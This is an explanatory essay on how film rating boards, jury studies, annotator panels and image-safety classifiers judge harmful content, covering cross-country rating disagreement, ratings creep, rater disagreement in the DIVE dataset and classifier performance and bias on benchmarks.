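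Rating boards sometimes rank films in opposite orders. The examples in Leenders and Eliashberg include the monster film *Godzilla* and the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding*. Sweden rated *Godzilla* 11 and the comedy suitable for all ages. Australia gave *Godzilla* a PG and the comedy the stronger M, which the researchers treated as minimum ages of 10 and 15. The American board gave both a PG-13. No single harm scale could match both the Swedish and Australian decisions, even with a separate threshold for each country. This is only one pair, chosen to illustrate disagreement, and nobody seems to have counted how common such reversals are, but the correlations for Sweden and Singapore suggest that they aren't rare.

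All this assumes that each board is right by its own standards. If ratings are meant to measure harm to a ten-year-old, Board 1 and Board 2 can't both be right unless children in the two countries react differently to the same scenes. Perhaps they do, since a child who has often seen nudity at the beach may take little notice of it on a screen. More likely, at least some of the ratings reflect what parents dislike rather than what hurts children. Those ratings are poor measures of harm, but that doesn't prove a good measure is impossible.

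### Looser ratings in the United States

Critics of the American board have long accused it of "ratings creep", a gradual loosening in which the same rating comes to allow stronger content. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health tested this on films from 1992 to 2003, using content scores from the same two companies as Price and colleagues. They examined 1,906 films, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *When an 'R' Rating Becomes 'PG'*. The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004) summarises where the content increased:

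- violence in films rated PG and PG-13
- sex in films rated PG, PG-13 and R
- profanity in films rated PG-13 and R

Thompson concluded that the criteria had become less strict. A popular illustration at the time was *The Santa Clause*, a 1994 family comedy rated PG. The National Catholic Register's *Hollywood 'Ratings Creep' Gets Creepy* recounts that USA Today used one company's scores to show that the film had less sex, violence and profanity than its 2002 sequel, which was rated G.

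A critic replied in Decent Films' *Ratings Creep?* that the first film deals with divorce and the break-up of a family, which could upset a child more than anything in the sequel. This objection to the example is fair, and it applies to content scores more generally. *Tár* would also score low for sex and violence, but the BBFC had good reasons for giving it a 15. The objection is weaker against the study as a whole, because it would hold only if films with a given rating had been losing troubling themes for a decade while gaining violence.

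More seriously, a category's average can rise without any change in the board's standards. Suppose a board gives a PG-13 to films that score up to 6 for violence. In one year the PG-13 films score 3, 4 and 5, and ten years later they score 4, 5 and 6. The average has risen from 4 to 5 because studios are making more violent films, but the board's limit is still 6.

A change in rating standards can also make both PG-13 and R films look more violent on average, even if the films themselves stay the same. For example, suppose three PG-13 films have violence scores of 2, 3 and 4, and three R films have scores of 5, 7 and 9. If the board relaxes its standards and gives a PG-13 to the film that scores 5, the PG-13 average rises from 3 to 3.5. The R average also rises, from 7 to 8, because R has lost its mildest film.

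Separating changes in films from changes in rating standards requires comparing the ratings that a given amount of violence gets in different years. Nalkur and colleagues (2010) came closest to this in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, which coded how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. Films became more explicit in both respects after the rating system began in 1968. But films violent enough for an R in earlier years were also increasingly getting a PG-13, which points to changed standards. The study found no such shift in the ratings for sex.

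Part of this shift may have come from the introduction of PG-13 in 1984. Leone and Barowski (2011), in *MPAA Ratings Creep*, avoided that problem by comparing only PG-13 films, from 1988, 1997 and 2006. Violence was significantly higher in the two later years, but other adult content did not rise similarly. With just 45 films, all from one category, they couldn't tell whether the limit for PG-13 had loosened or studios were making films closer to it. Together with the longer study, though, their result makes it quite likely that standards for violence loosened. The evidence on sex is mixed, because Thompson and Yokota found an increase that the other two studies did not.

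The share of films in each rating category has also changed. *Did limits on payments for tobacco placements in US movies affect how movies are made?* looked at 2,134 successful films from 1988 to 2011, mostly to study smoking. PG-13 films rose from 30.7% of the sample before 2000 to 46.2% afterwards, while R-rated films fell from 46.3% to 32.1%. Ratings creep could explain this shift, but so could studios choosing to make fewer films for adults. Follows found that sexual content in films has fallen by 40% since 2000, which should have moved some films out of the R category even if rating standards had stayed the same.

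In the 2025 survey, 85% of parents said that the films they had seen in the past year had the right ratings. Among the 220 who disagreed, 72% thought a rating had been too lenient. The American board is supposed to predict what parents think, so if parents have become more relaxed about violence, its ratings should become looser too. The rating may still help a parent choose a film today. But a researcher who pooled PG-13 films from 1988 and 2006 as examples of one level of violence would be mixing two standards.

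### Films that the British board rated twice

The clearest way to detect a change in a board's standards is to have it rate the same film again. The BBFC does this under its current guidelines whenever a distributor resubmits an old title.

The BBFC rated *Watership Down*, an animated film about rabbits searching for a new home, U in 1978 and raised it to PG when the distributor resubmitted it in 2022. The film's new content advice is "mild violence, threat, brief bloody images, language". The BBFC also raised *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* from U to PG in 2022.

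*Mary Poppins* was rated U in Britain from 1965 until 2024, when the British Board of Film Classification raised it to PG because a character uses the word "hottentots", an old and insulting name for a people of southern Africa. Screen Daily reported that this decision drew 56 of the 224 complaints about ratings that the board received that year. The new rating was based on dialogue, so a classifier given only the film's frames would have had no basis for changing its label.

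All three films moved towards a stricter rating, while American standards on violence were probably becoming more lenient. But the three films are not a fair sample, because distributors choose which titles to resubmit. *Straw Dogs* was first refused a rating and later received an 18 with its images unchanged, and the board's 2024 minutes confirm that older titles sometimes need a lower rating.

The BBFC revises its guidelines every four to five years, after consulting the public. The 2018 round involved 32 focus groups and 10,091 interviews. Researchers showed film viewers a list of 62 recent titles and asked whether they agreed with the ratings of those they had seen, and 92% did. The 15 rating caused the most disagreement. Adults who objected to it mostly wanted those films rated higher, while teenagers wanted them rated lower.

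The 92% agreement came from viewers judging ratings that the board had already published. Saying that a 15 seems about right is much easier than choosing 15 independently, so the figure is better evidence that people accept the ratings than that they would have chosen the same ones themselves.

For the next round, in 2023, the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) consulted 12,000 people and tested 33 feature films, 28 trailers and 151 clips. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024) announced stricter ratings for some content and more lenient ratings for other content.

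| Content | Change in the 2024 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Especially intense violence, at any rating | Stricter |
| Sex scenes on the border between 12A and 15 | Stricter |
| Insults with sexual or misogynistic overtones | Stricter |
| Cannabis at 12A, if brief and not glamorised | Looser |
| Solvent misuse | Looser |
| Some sex references on the border between 15 and 18, especially jokes | Looser |

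A board that changes its guidelines over time creates the same problem for classifiers as the two invented boards. Suppose one film has an intense fight and another has a character who briefly smokes cannabis, and both are close to the border between 12A and 15. The cannabis film might have got the higher rating under the old guidelines, while the fight film might get it under the new ones. Raising or lowering an old classifier's threshold could not reproduce that change, because it would move both films in the same direction. The classifier would need new labels or new instructions.

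It is less clear how much of the change came from people changing their minds. Different research companies ran the two consultations, with different methods and test material. The proportion of film viewers in the BBFC's sample who practised a religion also fell, from 29% in 2013 to 16% in 2018. Religious viewers are more likely to think that films get too low a rating, and the 2019 report suggests that their smaller share may help to explain more liberal attitudes overall. Average opinion could therefore have moved even if no individual viewer had changed position.

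The consultations also measure public concern, which is only loosely related to harm. The change on solvents is a partial exception, because expert advice to the board supported the public's view.

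## What people say when many of them judge the same material

The BBFC's surveys asked viewers about ratings it had already published. Researchers can learn more by showing people the material itself and asking each person to judge it privately. They have a practical reason to do this in American obscenity cases, because the *Miller* test depends on community standards that courts don't require anyone to measure.

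### Residents watch the films on trial

Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues (1991), in *Estimating Community Standards*, randomly assigned a cross-section of residents of the county around Charlotte, North Carolina, to view either sexually explicit material named in criminal charges or an ordinary control film. Most of those who saw the charged material said that it did not appeal to a shameful or morbid interest in sex and stayed within what the average local adult tolerated. Fewer people thought the films appealed to such an interest after watching them than before.

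A second study, from Memphis, compared sex with violence. Federal prosecutors had charged Ellwest Stereo Theaters over three sex videos. In March 1990, Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues recruited 123 people from the five counties that supplied the jurors (*Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence*, 1995). Seventy-five watched one of the charged videos and 23 watched a mainstream film. The other 25 watched an hour of clips from R-rated horror and crime films, in which people stab, shoot and dismember women. Nobody had prosecuted those films, and ordinary video shops rented them out. Before viewing, everyone answered questions about a written description of such material, and afterwards they answered the same questions again.

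| | Before viewing | After viewing |
|---|---|---|
| **Sex videos** | | |
| Acceptable to me for adults to obtain and watch | 81% | 77% |
| What they show is acceptable to me | 77% | 73% |
| My community tolerates adults watching them | 79% | 73% |
| **Violent clips** | | |
| Acceptable to me for adults to obtain and watch | 79% | 58% |
| What they show is acceptable to me | 75% | 50% |
| My community tolerates adults watching them | 83% | 87% |

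The researchers concluded that the law was wrong about what this community disapproved of. Prosecutors were charging people over videos that most residents accepted, while obscenity law did not cover the violence that many of them rejected. Those who had seen a sex video also imagined it with scenes of rape and bondage, and then with performers under 18. On an eight-point scale where higher numbers mean less acceptable, the average rating rose from 3.6 for the original video to 5.4 for the first imagined version and 7.0 for the second.

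The result for violence is less reliable than it looks in the table. The percentages are consistent with 24 respondents, so the fall from 79% to 58% would be a net change of five people. The violent clips also came from four different films and lacked the surrounding story, while the sex videos ran in full. People might have reacted differently to one of the horror films if they had watched the whole thing.

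The 77% for sex in the table is probably too high because it comes from volunteers. Of the 496 people who completed the recruiting interview, 242 refused to watch any film. Those who took part were less religious than the people in a larger telephone survey, where only 57% found it acceptable for adults to watch such videos. The researchers estimated how the refusers would have answered and put overall acceptance at around 70%. The plausible range was 55% to 85% if the refusers differed moderately from the volunteers, and 40% to 100% if they differed a lot. Ellwest paid for the study, and one of Ellwest's lawyers co-wrote it. A majority in favour still seems likely, but one much smaller than 77%.

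People also misjudged what their neighbours thought. In Charlotte, far more residents thought they should be free to watch the films than believed the community tolerated them. Linz and colleagues suspect that two years of well-publicised arrests and convictions had persuaded residents that everyone else disapproved. If so, prosecutions help to create the standard that the next jury applies. In Memphis, viewers made the opposite mistake about violence. Only half accepted what the clips showed, but 83% thought the community tolerated it. Some of that gap may come from the wording, because the questionnaire used "accept" for people's own views and "tolerates" for the community's.

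Scott, Eitle and Skovron (1990), in *Obscenity and the Law*, questioned a random sample of adults and found that people's own standards best predicted what they took the community's standard to be. A juror who reports what the community thinks may therefore mostly be reporting a personal view.

Even if we measured everyone's opinion accurately, we would still have to combine the opinions into one standard. In *The Problem of Obscenity*, Alan Miller uses social choice theory, the mathematics of turning individual judgements into a collective one, to show that no community standard can satisfy a set of conditions he considers desirable. He concludes that community standards "do not and cannot exist". That is too strong unless all his conditions are essential. A town could accept a standard that violates one of them, as it accepts imperfect voting rules, but it would have to choose which one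 to give up.

### A thousand generated pictures and 637 raters

The most detailed evidence on generated pictures comes from DIVE, a dataset that Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whose View of Safety?* They recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, spread evenly over 30 groups defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. One group, for example, was Black women aged 18 to 27.

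DIVE contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the resulting picture, of which 300 are sexually explicit, 250 violent and 450 biased. The pictures came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find innocent-sounding prompts that lead image generators to produce something harmful. The prompts include "beautiful secretary" and "people being taken by a tornado". Each rater judged about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings. Raters scored how harmful they personally found a pair, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely), and then how harmful other people would find it. They could also answer "unsure". The researchers mixed in harmless pairs, such as one with a photo of an Irish dog, to catch raters who weren't paying attention.

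Inter-rater reliability in DIVE was 0.24, far below the 0.786 that two labellers reached in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. But the DIVE team had deliberately chosen pairs that people disagreed about, giving priority to those with the most evenly divided verdicts from the original contest. Every pair in that contest had six verdicts, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from policy raters, who label images by a written safety policy.

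| Verdicts of "unsafe", out of six | Share of the original pairs | Share of DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the submitter) | 34% | 37% |
| 2 to 4 | 17% | 53% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 44% | 6% |

Leaving out the clear cases lowers reliability even if the raters are just as careful, because the measure compares how much people disagree about a single picture with how much the pictures differ from each other. If the same raters had judged a mixture of fruit bowls and killings, reliability would have been much higher. The figure of 0.24 therefore applies to borderline pictures and doesn't measure how often people disagree about ordinary images.

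All the raters had agreed in advance to take part in studies with harmful content, so the sample probably lacks the people most upset by such pictures.

### How much the groups differed

The researchers compared groups by the probability that a person from one group gives a higher harm score than a person from the other. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
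|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Aged 18–27 above aged 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The gaps for gender and ethnicity are too consistent to be due to chance, but modest. On the scale from 0 to 4, women rated harm to themselves at 1.08 on average and men at 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. If you guessed that a Black rater had given a higher score than a White rater, you would be right about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if you guessed at random. The difference for age is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

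People within a demographic group also disagreed almost as much as people in general. Reliability was 0.25 among women, 0.26 among Black raters and 0.27 among White raters. It was slightly higher in narrower groups, reaching 0.33 in the most cohesive one, Black raters aged 18 to 27. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, but these figures support the weaker claim that groups differ on average, although a person's group is little help in predicting how they will judge a particular picture.

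Small average differences can still change labels near a threshold. To see how often, the researchers simulated an ordinary labelling project. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set and checked which pairs fell on different sides of the cut-off. Of the 450 bias pairs, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (only around 6%) that the remaining raters would probably have passed. A company that recruited only from the remaining groups would probably have missed them.

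In every group, people on average rated the pictures as more harmful to others than to themselves. If the raters resembled those others, the two averages should have been about equal, so perhaps people overestimate how easily others take offence. But in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis from the same project, the question was how harmful "any other people" would find the image. Some raters may have pictured the most sensitive person they could think of, which is close to the old *Hicklin* rule. White women in particular often explained a high score by saying how the picture might affect somebody else. One wrote that a picture might offend Argentinians because it showed them living in poverty.

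### Policy raters, classifiers and an artificial rater

DIVE also compares three sources of binary labels on the same 1,000 pairs. The policy raters' majority marked 24% unsafe, ShieldGemma 2 marked 25%, and LlavaGuard, another classifier built on a language model, marked 34%. Policy raters and ShieldGemma 2 often flagged different pairs, even though their totals were almost the same. All three sources agreed on "unsafe" for only 88 pairs (about 9%) and on "safe" for 51%, and they disagreed on the remaining 40%.

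The three would all have flagged the same 20 or so pairs if they had chosen at random at those rates, and could all have flagged the same 240 or so if they had been looking for exactly the same thing. Agreement depended heavily on the type of harm, since all three flagged 51 of the 300 explicit pairs but only 16 of the 450 bias pairs. This set had few clear cases, so the overlap would probably have been larger on the whole contest collection.

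In the 2024 analysis, 25% of the images were safe according to most policy raters but unsafe according to the diverse raters. The raters disagreed most about bias. For violence, the diverse raters were often more lenient, and gave a score of zero to many pairs that the policy raters had rejected. Moving the policy raters' threshold couldn't fix both differences, just as one harm score can't serve two film boards with different priorities.

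The missed bias may be a blind spot, as Rastogi and colleagues suggest, but the policy raters and the diverse raters were answering different questions. A policy rater decides whether a pair breaks the rules, and if the rules allow stereotypes, the rater is right to mark a provocative picture of a secretary safe. The researchers also took the higher of each person's two harm scores before finding the most common score for a pair, which makes the diverse raters look stricter than their personal reactions were.

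For bias, the prompt can matter as much as the picture. A photograph of five white men in lab coats is unremarkable as a portrait of an actual team, but as a response to "a group of typical scientists", one of the prompts in DIVE, it suggests that scientists are white men. DIVE's raters always saw the prompt and the picture together, so their scores can't show how much of the harm came from each.

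Collecting 32 ratings per picture is expensive, so the team tested whether a language model could supply them. They asked a small version of Google's Gemma to score each pair, either without further guidance or from the perspective of a group such as Asian women aged 44 and over. They then compared the model's ranking of the pairs with that group's ranking. The correlation was 0.024 without the demographic details and about 0.23 with them. Adding examples of human ratings did not help.

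Even the better result is weak, and the improvement may have little to do with demographics. In the instructions printed in the paper, only the versions that named a group also included the explanation that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. A fairer test would include this explanation every time and also try naming the wrong group.

### What a majority vote discards

Most labelling projects keep only the majority's verdict, as *ShieldCLIP* did. In this invented example, 25 people judge three pictures.

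| Picture | "Unsafe" | "Safe" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | unsafe |
| B | 13 | 12 | unsafe |
| C | 12 | 13 | safe |

A and B get the same label, although nobody defended A and nearly half the panel defended B. B and C get opposite labels because of one person's judgment. Anyone who sees only the last column would think B is more like A than like C.

The label for B is also close to a coin toss. Suppose 52% of the population would call it unsafe, the same share as on this panel. A new panel of five people chosen at random would give it the majority label "unsafe" only 54% of the time, so repeating the work would reverse the label in almost half of all attempts. A classifier trained on thousands of pictures like B can partly recover from this, because the conflicting labels push its score towards the middle. A test set, however, counts one answer for B as correct and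 the other as an error, so a classifier can gain or lose accuracy on such pictures by luck.

A majority vote also hides who was outvoted. Suppose a panel splits 20 to 5 in favour of "safe" on each of 100 pictures. The finished dataset looks the same whether the five dissenters are different people each time or always the same five. Nobody is outvoted very often if the dissenters change, but a fixed group of five, perhaps the only members of a religious minority on the panel, would be outvoted on all 100 pictures.

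### Mistakes or different values

People who aggregate labels usually assume that each picture has a correct answer and that disagreement is noise. Critics reply that people may disagree because they view harm differently, and that averaging their labels silences some of them. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, add a third possible cause, an unclear policy. A ban on "offensive language", for example, leaves open whether a history lesson may quote it. Each cause needs a different remedy. Training helps raters who misunderstood the task, and rewriting helps when the policy is unclear. When values differ, somebody has to decide whose view should count.

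Several kinds of evidence can help to tell these causes apart, though most of it comes from text.

A few careless verdicts should matter less as the number of raters grows. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The raters kept disagreeing as more ratings were collected, and noise alone could not explain it. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation, but an ambiguous question would produce the same pattern.

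*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some people labelled hateful and others merely offensive. The labellers highlighted the words that justified their choice. The overlap between two people's highlights, where 1 means identical words, averaged 0.586 when they chose different labels and 0.568 when they chose the same one. Those who disagreed had evidently read the same words but differed on whether they were hateful or merely offensive. This is evidence against misreading as the cause of the disagreement, but the paper does not treat it as proof that the labellers held different values.

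*Jury Duty* (2026) found a similar result with pairs of generated images that differed only in a cultural cue. Groups of raters from different cultures agreed on what the images showed, but their evaluations were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. The images were designed to bring out cultural differences, and the gap was smaller with real photographs.

Random mistakes would not line up with gender or ethnicity, so DIVE's group differences are unlikely to be pure error, but they are too small to explain most of the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues look at individual raters instead. They record which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, each text contains, and fit a simple set of rules that predicts one person's labels from those concepts. The rules might show that one rater rejects any mention of a weapon while another rejects only instructions for using one. In tests on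 labels produced by language models, the rules predicted the labels with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers applied the method to human ratings of chatbot conversations, they found both unclear instructions and differences in priorities between demographic groups. They admit that the two can be hard to separate, because making a vague instruction precise often means choosing between values.

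A simpler check would be to show the same people the same pictures again a month later. Someone who reverses half of their verdicts doesn't have a firm view for a majority to override. DIVE did not include such a retest, so nobody knows how much of its disagreement would persist in a second round. Carelessness looks like a minor cause, but it is still unclear how much of the disagreement comes from vague questions and how much from different values.

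### The same question in several countries

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. Eight of the 1,062 candidates did, including DIVE. They sorted countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and tested whether a rater's zone helped predict the ratings. It did in six of the datasets, even after they accounted for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity.

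Cultural zone again had a small effect. On average, it explained about 5% of the variation between raters, about as much as demographics did. But the differences were concentrated in certain items. The researchers estimate that labelling without regard to culture would mark roughly 10% of items as safe even though people from some cultures consider them unsafe. They also tested newer language models as substitutes for raters and found that they did not reliably match the judgments of people from different cultures. The models were more useful for identifying items on which those people were likely to disagree, so that a project could focus its human ratings on those items.

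This makes it hard to rely on *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which had a language model score prompts as personas from six regions. Each persona gave the highest scores to harmful references from its own region. For North American references, the North American persona gave an average score of 7.52, while the other five averaged 6.17. This pattern is plausible because an outsider may not recognise a coded insult, but the answers are simulated, so they don't show how people from these regions would respond.

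*Back to the Communities* (2025) asked people in several countries about generated pictures of their own cultures. The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture but marked none as demeaning. Many evaluators found the pictures of Uganda demeaning, possibly because they showed only poor, rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. A "contains a stereotype" label would not distinguish between the two countries' pictures. However, the evaluators judged different pictures, so the study can't show whether their judgments differed because of the people or because of how the generator portrays their countries.

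Separating them would require people in many countries to judge the same pictures. In four of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues found, balanced numbers of raters from each country judged the same items, but those items were all text.

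## How image-safety classifiers perform when context matters

A classifier's designers decide beforehand which kinds of harm it will detect, so unlike human raters, it can't flag a picture for a reason that nobody anticipated.

### What each design can detect

NudeNet, which researchers often use to test image generators, detects exposed body parts, so it would not flag a picture of a massacre in which the victims were clothed.

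The safety checker in early versions of Stable Diffusion converts each picture into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for 17 fixed concepts. If the picture is too close to any of them, the checker replaces it with a black image. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) note in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* that the developers have not revealed the concepts. According to *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022), the checker targets sexual content and ignores violence and gore. In that study it blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76% of the total, including some generated for the harmless phrase "System Clock".

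Q16, another common classifier, sorts pictures into morally positive and morally negative. The negative category includes violence and degradation but not sexual content. Because Q16 and NudeNet detect mostly different content, researchers often run them together and call a picture unsafe if either one flags it.

Newer classifiers built on vision-language models, which take in a picture and written instructions together, can cover many more kinds of harm, but someone still has to decide which kinds to list. For example, a poster with dangerous medical advice fits none of the ten categories in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, although OpenAI's policy for DALL·E had a separate category for health.

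### Results by type of harm

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight classifiers on eleven kinds of harm taken from that OpenAI policy. The researchers collected 12,932 pictures from the web and from a gallery of AI-generated images. Two of the researchers judged each picture, and a third voted when they disagreed. They set aside 2,786 that they couldn't judge, such as blurry ones, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures. Inter-rater reliability was only moderate (0.47), so some of the classifiers' "errors" are on pictures that the researchers disagreed about.

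The benchmark scores classifiers by a measure called F1, which penalises both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false positives + false negatives)

A hit is an unsafe picture that the classifier flags. If a classifier scores 80 hits out of 100 unsafe pictures but also flags 20 harmless ones, its F1 is 160/200, or 0.8.

| Type of harm | Best of five older classifiers | GPT-4V (OpenAI's vision-language model) |
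|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.785 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.839 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.738 |
| Harassment | 0.475 | 0.681 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | 0.590 |
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.423 |

The classifiers did best on harms that are plain to see. Recognising hate depends more on knowing what a symbol means, and both Q16 and GPT-4V missed 58 hateful pictures, some with Neo-Nazi tattoos. Models can learn to recognise such symbols, so better training could fix this failure.

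Q16 had a higher F1 than GPT-4V at detecting hateful pictures because it wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones, compared with 42.5% for GPT-4V. But Q16 also missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures, while GPT-4V missed 14.4%. A website that sends flagged pictures to human reviewers might well prefer GPT-4V.

Classifiers also did better on the kind of picture they were trained on. The Stable Diffusion checker's F1 for sexual content fell from 0.833 on web pictures to 0.727 on AI-generated ones. MultiHeaded, a classifier trained only on AI-generated pictures, scored 0.692 on web pictures and 0.815 on AI-generated ones.

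Results on art are harder to interpret. When Qu and colleagues turned unsafe photographs into oil paintings, classifiers trained on photographs generally flagged fewer of them as the style grew stronger. The researchers counted each unflagged painting as a miss because the content was the same, but called it an open question whether unsafe content in artistic form is still unsafe. The classifiers may have failed to recognise the content, but some people would agree that the paintings are safe.

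*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) examines the opposite complaint, that classifiers flag too much art. It tested three classifiers on contemporary art that had already faced censorship and on works from WikiArt, an online art collection. All three wrongly flagged a larger share of the censored works than of the WikiArt works. The classifier with the fewest false positives was more permissive about nudity in general, not better at telling art from pornography. Raising a classifier's threshold for flagging images would have the same effect.

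Classifiers can be extremely accurate on easy pictures. Leu and colleagues ran three of them on 11,685 photographs without any people, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 1, 10 and 131 pictures. Classifiers are less reliable on a broader mix of images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared three safety checkers with human labels, and the weakest was the Stable Diffusion checker, which isn't built to detect most kinds of harm.

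### The same picture under different policies

UnsafeBench gives each picture one correct label. Two benchmarks from 2026 pair the same picture with different policies. For example, a medical education policy may allow nudity in a medical setting while a family website's policy blocks all nudity, so a photograph of a nude patient being examined is safe under the first policy and unsafe under the second.

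*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,000 cases built from 265 pictures. Each case combines a picture with seven policies, covering nudity, violence and five other risks, and the picture is unsafe if it breaks any of them. Of the 265 pictures, 262 are safe in some cases and unsafe in others. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and fixed rules turned the majority's answers into the correct label for each case.

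A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it gets one of the two wrong however well it recognises the picture's content. About half of the cases are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" would be about 50% accurate. The "policy shift score" in the table runs from 0 to 100, and a model earns credit only when it correctly handles the change of label on the same picture.

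| | Correct | Policy shift score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta's classifier) | 51.4% | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 | 5.96 |
| People | 89.0% | not reported | not reported |

The two specialised classifiers did about as well as random guessing. People reached 89% with the same pictures and policies, so most of the cases are solvable. A classifier that Song and colleagues trained for the task reached 78.1%. Newer models may already have narrowed the gap with people.

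The researchers chose pictures whose label depends on the policy, so these results are weak evidence about how accurate the classifiers are on ordinary pictures. A company with one stable policy might never have this problem, and ShieldGemma 2 would give it each answer in about an eighth of a second.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 62 pairs of pictures, each an unsafe picture and a copy with the offending detail edited out. People labelled the pictures under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. QwenGuard, a classifier trained on a single set of rules, was right about only 16% of the pictures under the most permissive policy. Llama Guard was right about all of them under that policy, but it caught none of the pictures banned by three of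 the others.

The strictest and most permissive policies are deliberately odd, and few companies would adopt either. In a more realistic case, the policy explicitly allowed guns in museum exhibits, but QwenGuard marked a picture of a revolver in what looks like a museum display as unsafe because it showed a firearm. The setting was visible, so a better classifier could have applied the exception, and one that Piao and colleagues trained did.

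QwenGuard scored 84.6 out of 100 on the benchmark paired with its training data, but 43.6 on UnsafeBench. The two benchmarks have different images as well as different labeling policies, so policy can't explain the whole drop. Still, a classifier's high score on such a paired benchmark is weak evidence that it detects harm under other definitions.

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) took the reverse approach, holding the policy fixed and varying the image. Its 3,020 images come in pairs that differ only in a detail that matters to the policy, such as an insulting gesture. Vision-language models had trouble telling the paired images apart. This is a problem of perception, separate from the one that changing the policy exposes.

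### Women's bodies and sexual scores

For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. Microsoft's tool gave two women in underwear a score of 96% for "raciness" and two men in underwear 14%. All three companies' tools gave sexual or nudity labels to a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a breast examination.

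One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested Microsoft's tool on himself. He scored below 22% when bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when someone held the bra next to him. The tool evidently associated the bra itself with sexual content.

Leu and colleagues measured the pattern on a much larger scale, using more than 22,000 photographs of people from two collections that contained nothing sexual or violent. All three classifiers they tested wrongly flagged women more often than men, by as much as 17.9 percentage points. Most of the women were doing ordinary things like eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. The classifiers also made more mistakes on younger people and on people with lighter skin. The researchers had no properly labelled set of unsafe pictures, so they counted only false positives and couldn't show whether the classifiers miss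 more sexual pictures of men.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told The Guardian that the company's initial results did not suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women. The audit by Leu and colleagues doesn't directly contradict her, because it tested other classifiers. Google told the newspaper it was still improving its classifiers, and Amazon said its tool only labels what it detects and leaves judgements about appropriateness to human moderators. Amazon's statement fairly describes what a label should do, but such a label helps only if the customer has moderators and doesn't automatically block whatever the tool flags.

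Training on more varied pictures could probably remove much of this gap, since people can easily classify a picture of a woman eating lunch. It would not determine how revealing an outfit must be to count as racy, which varies between cultures.

The bias also matters when researchers use the label as a measurement. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a nudity classifier to study how image generators portray women and men, and warned that such classifiers may flag women more often. Any difference it found could come partly from the generator and partly from the classifier. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) used a newer classifier with four levels, from "neutral" to "high", alongside a direct measure of bare skin:

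skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

Each term in the formula is an area in the picture. The formula treats men's and women's skin alike, but it gives a high score to a swimmer and a low score to a fully dressed person in a degrading pose.

### Two pictures that Facebook took down

In October 2020 someone in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram, which Facebook owns, to raise awareness of breast cancer. It combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post, though Facebook's rules, which banned most such nudity, allowed it for breast-cancer awareness.

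The user appealed to the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. The Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains that the software did not recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written on the picture in Portuguese. Facebook restored the post in December after the Board took the case, but this was too late for the October campaign. The Board formally overturned the removal in January 2021.

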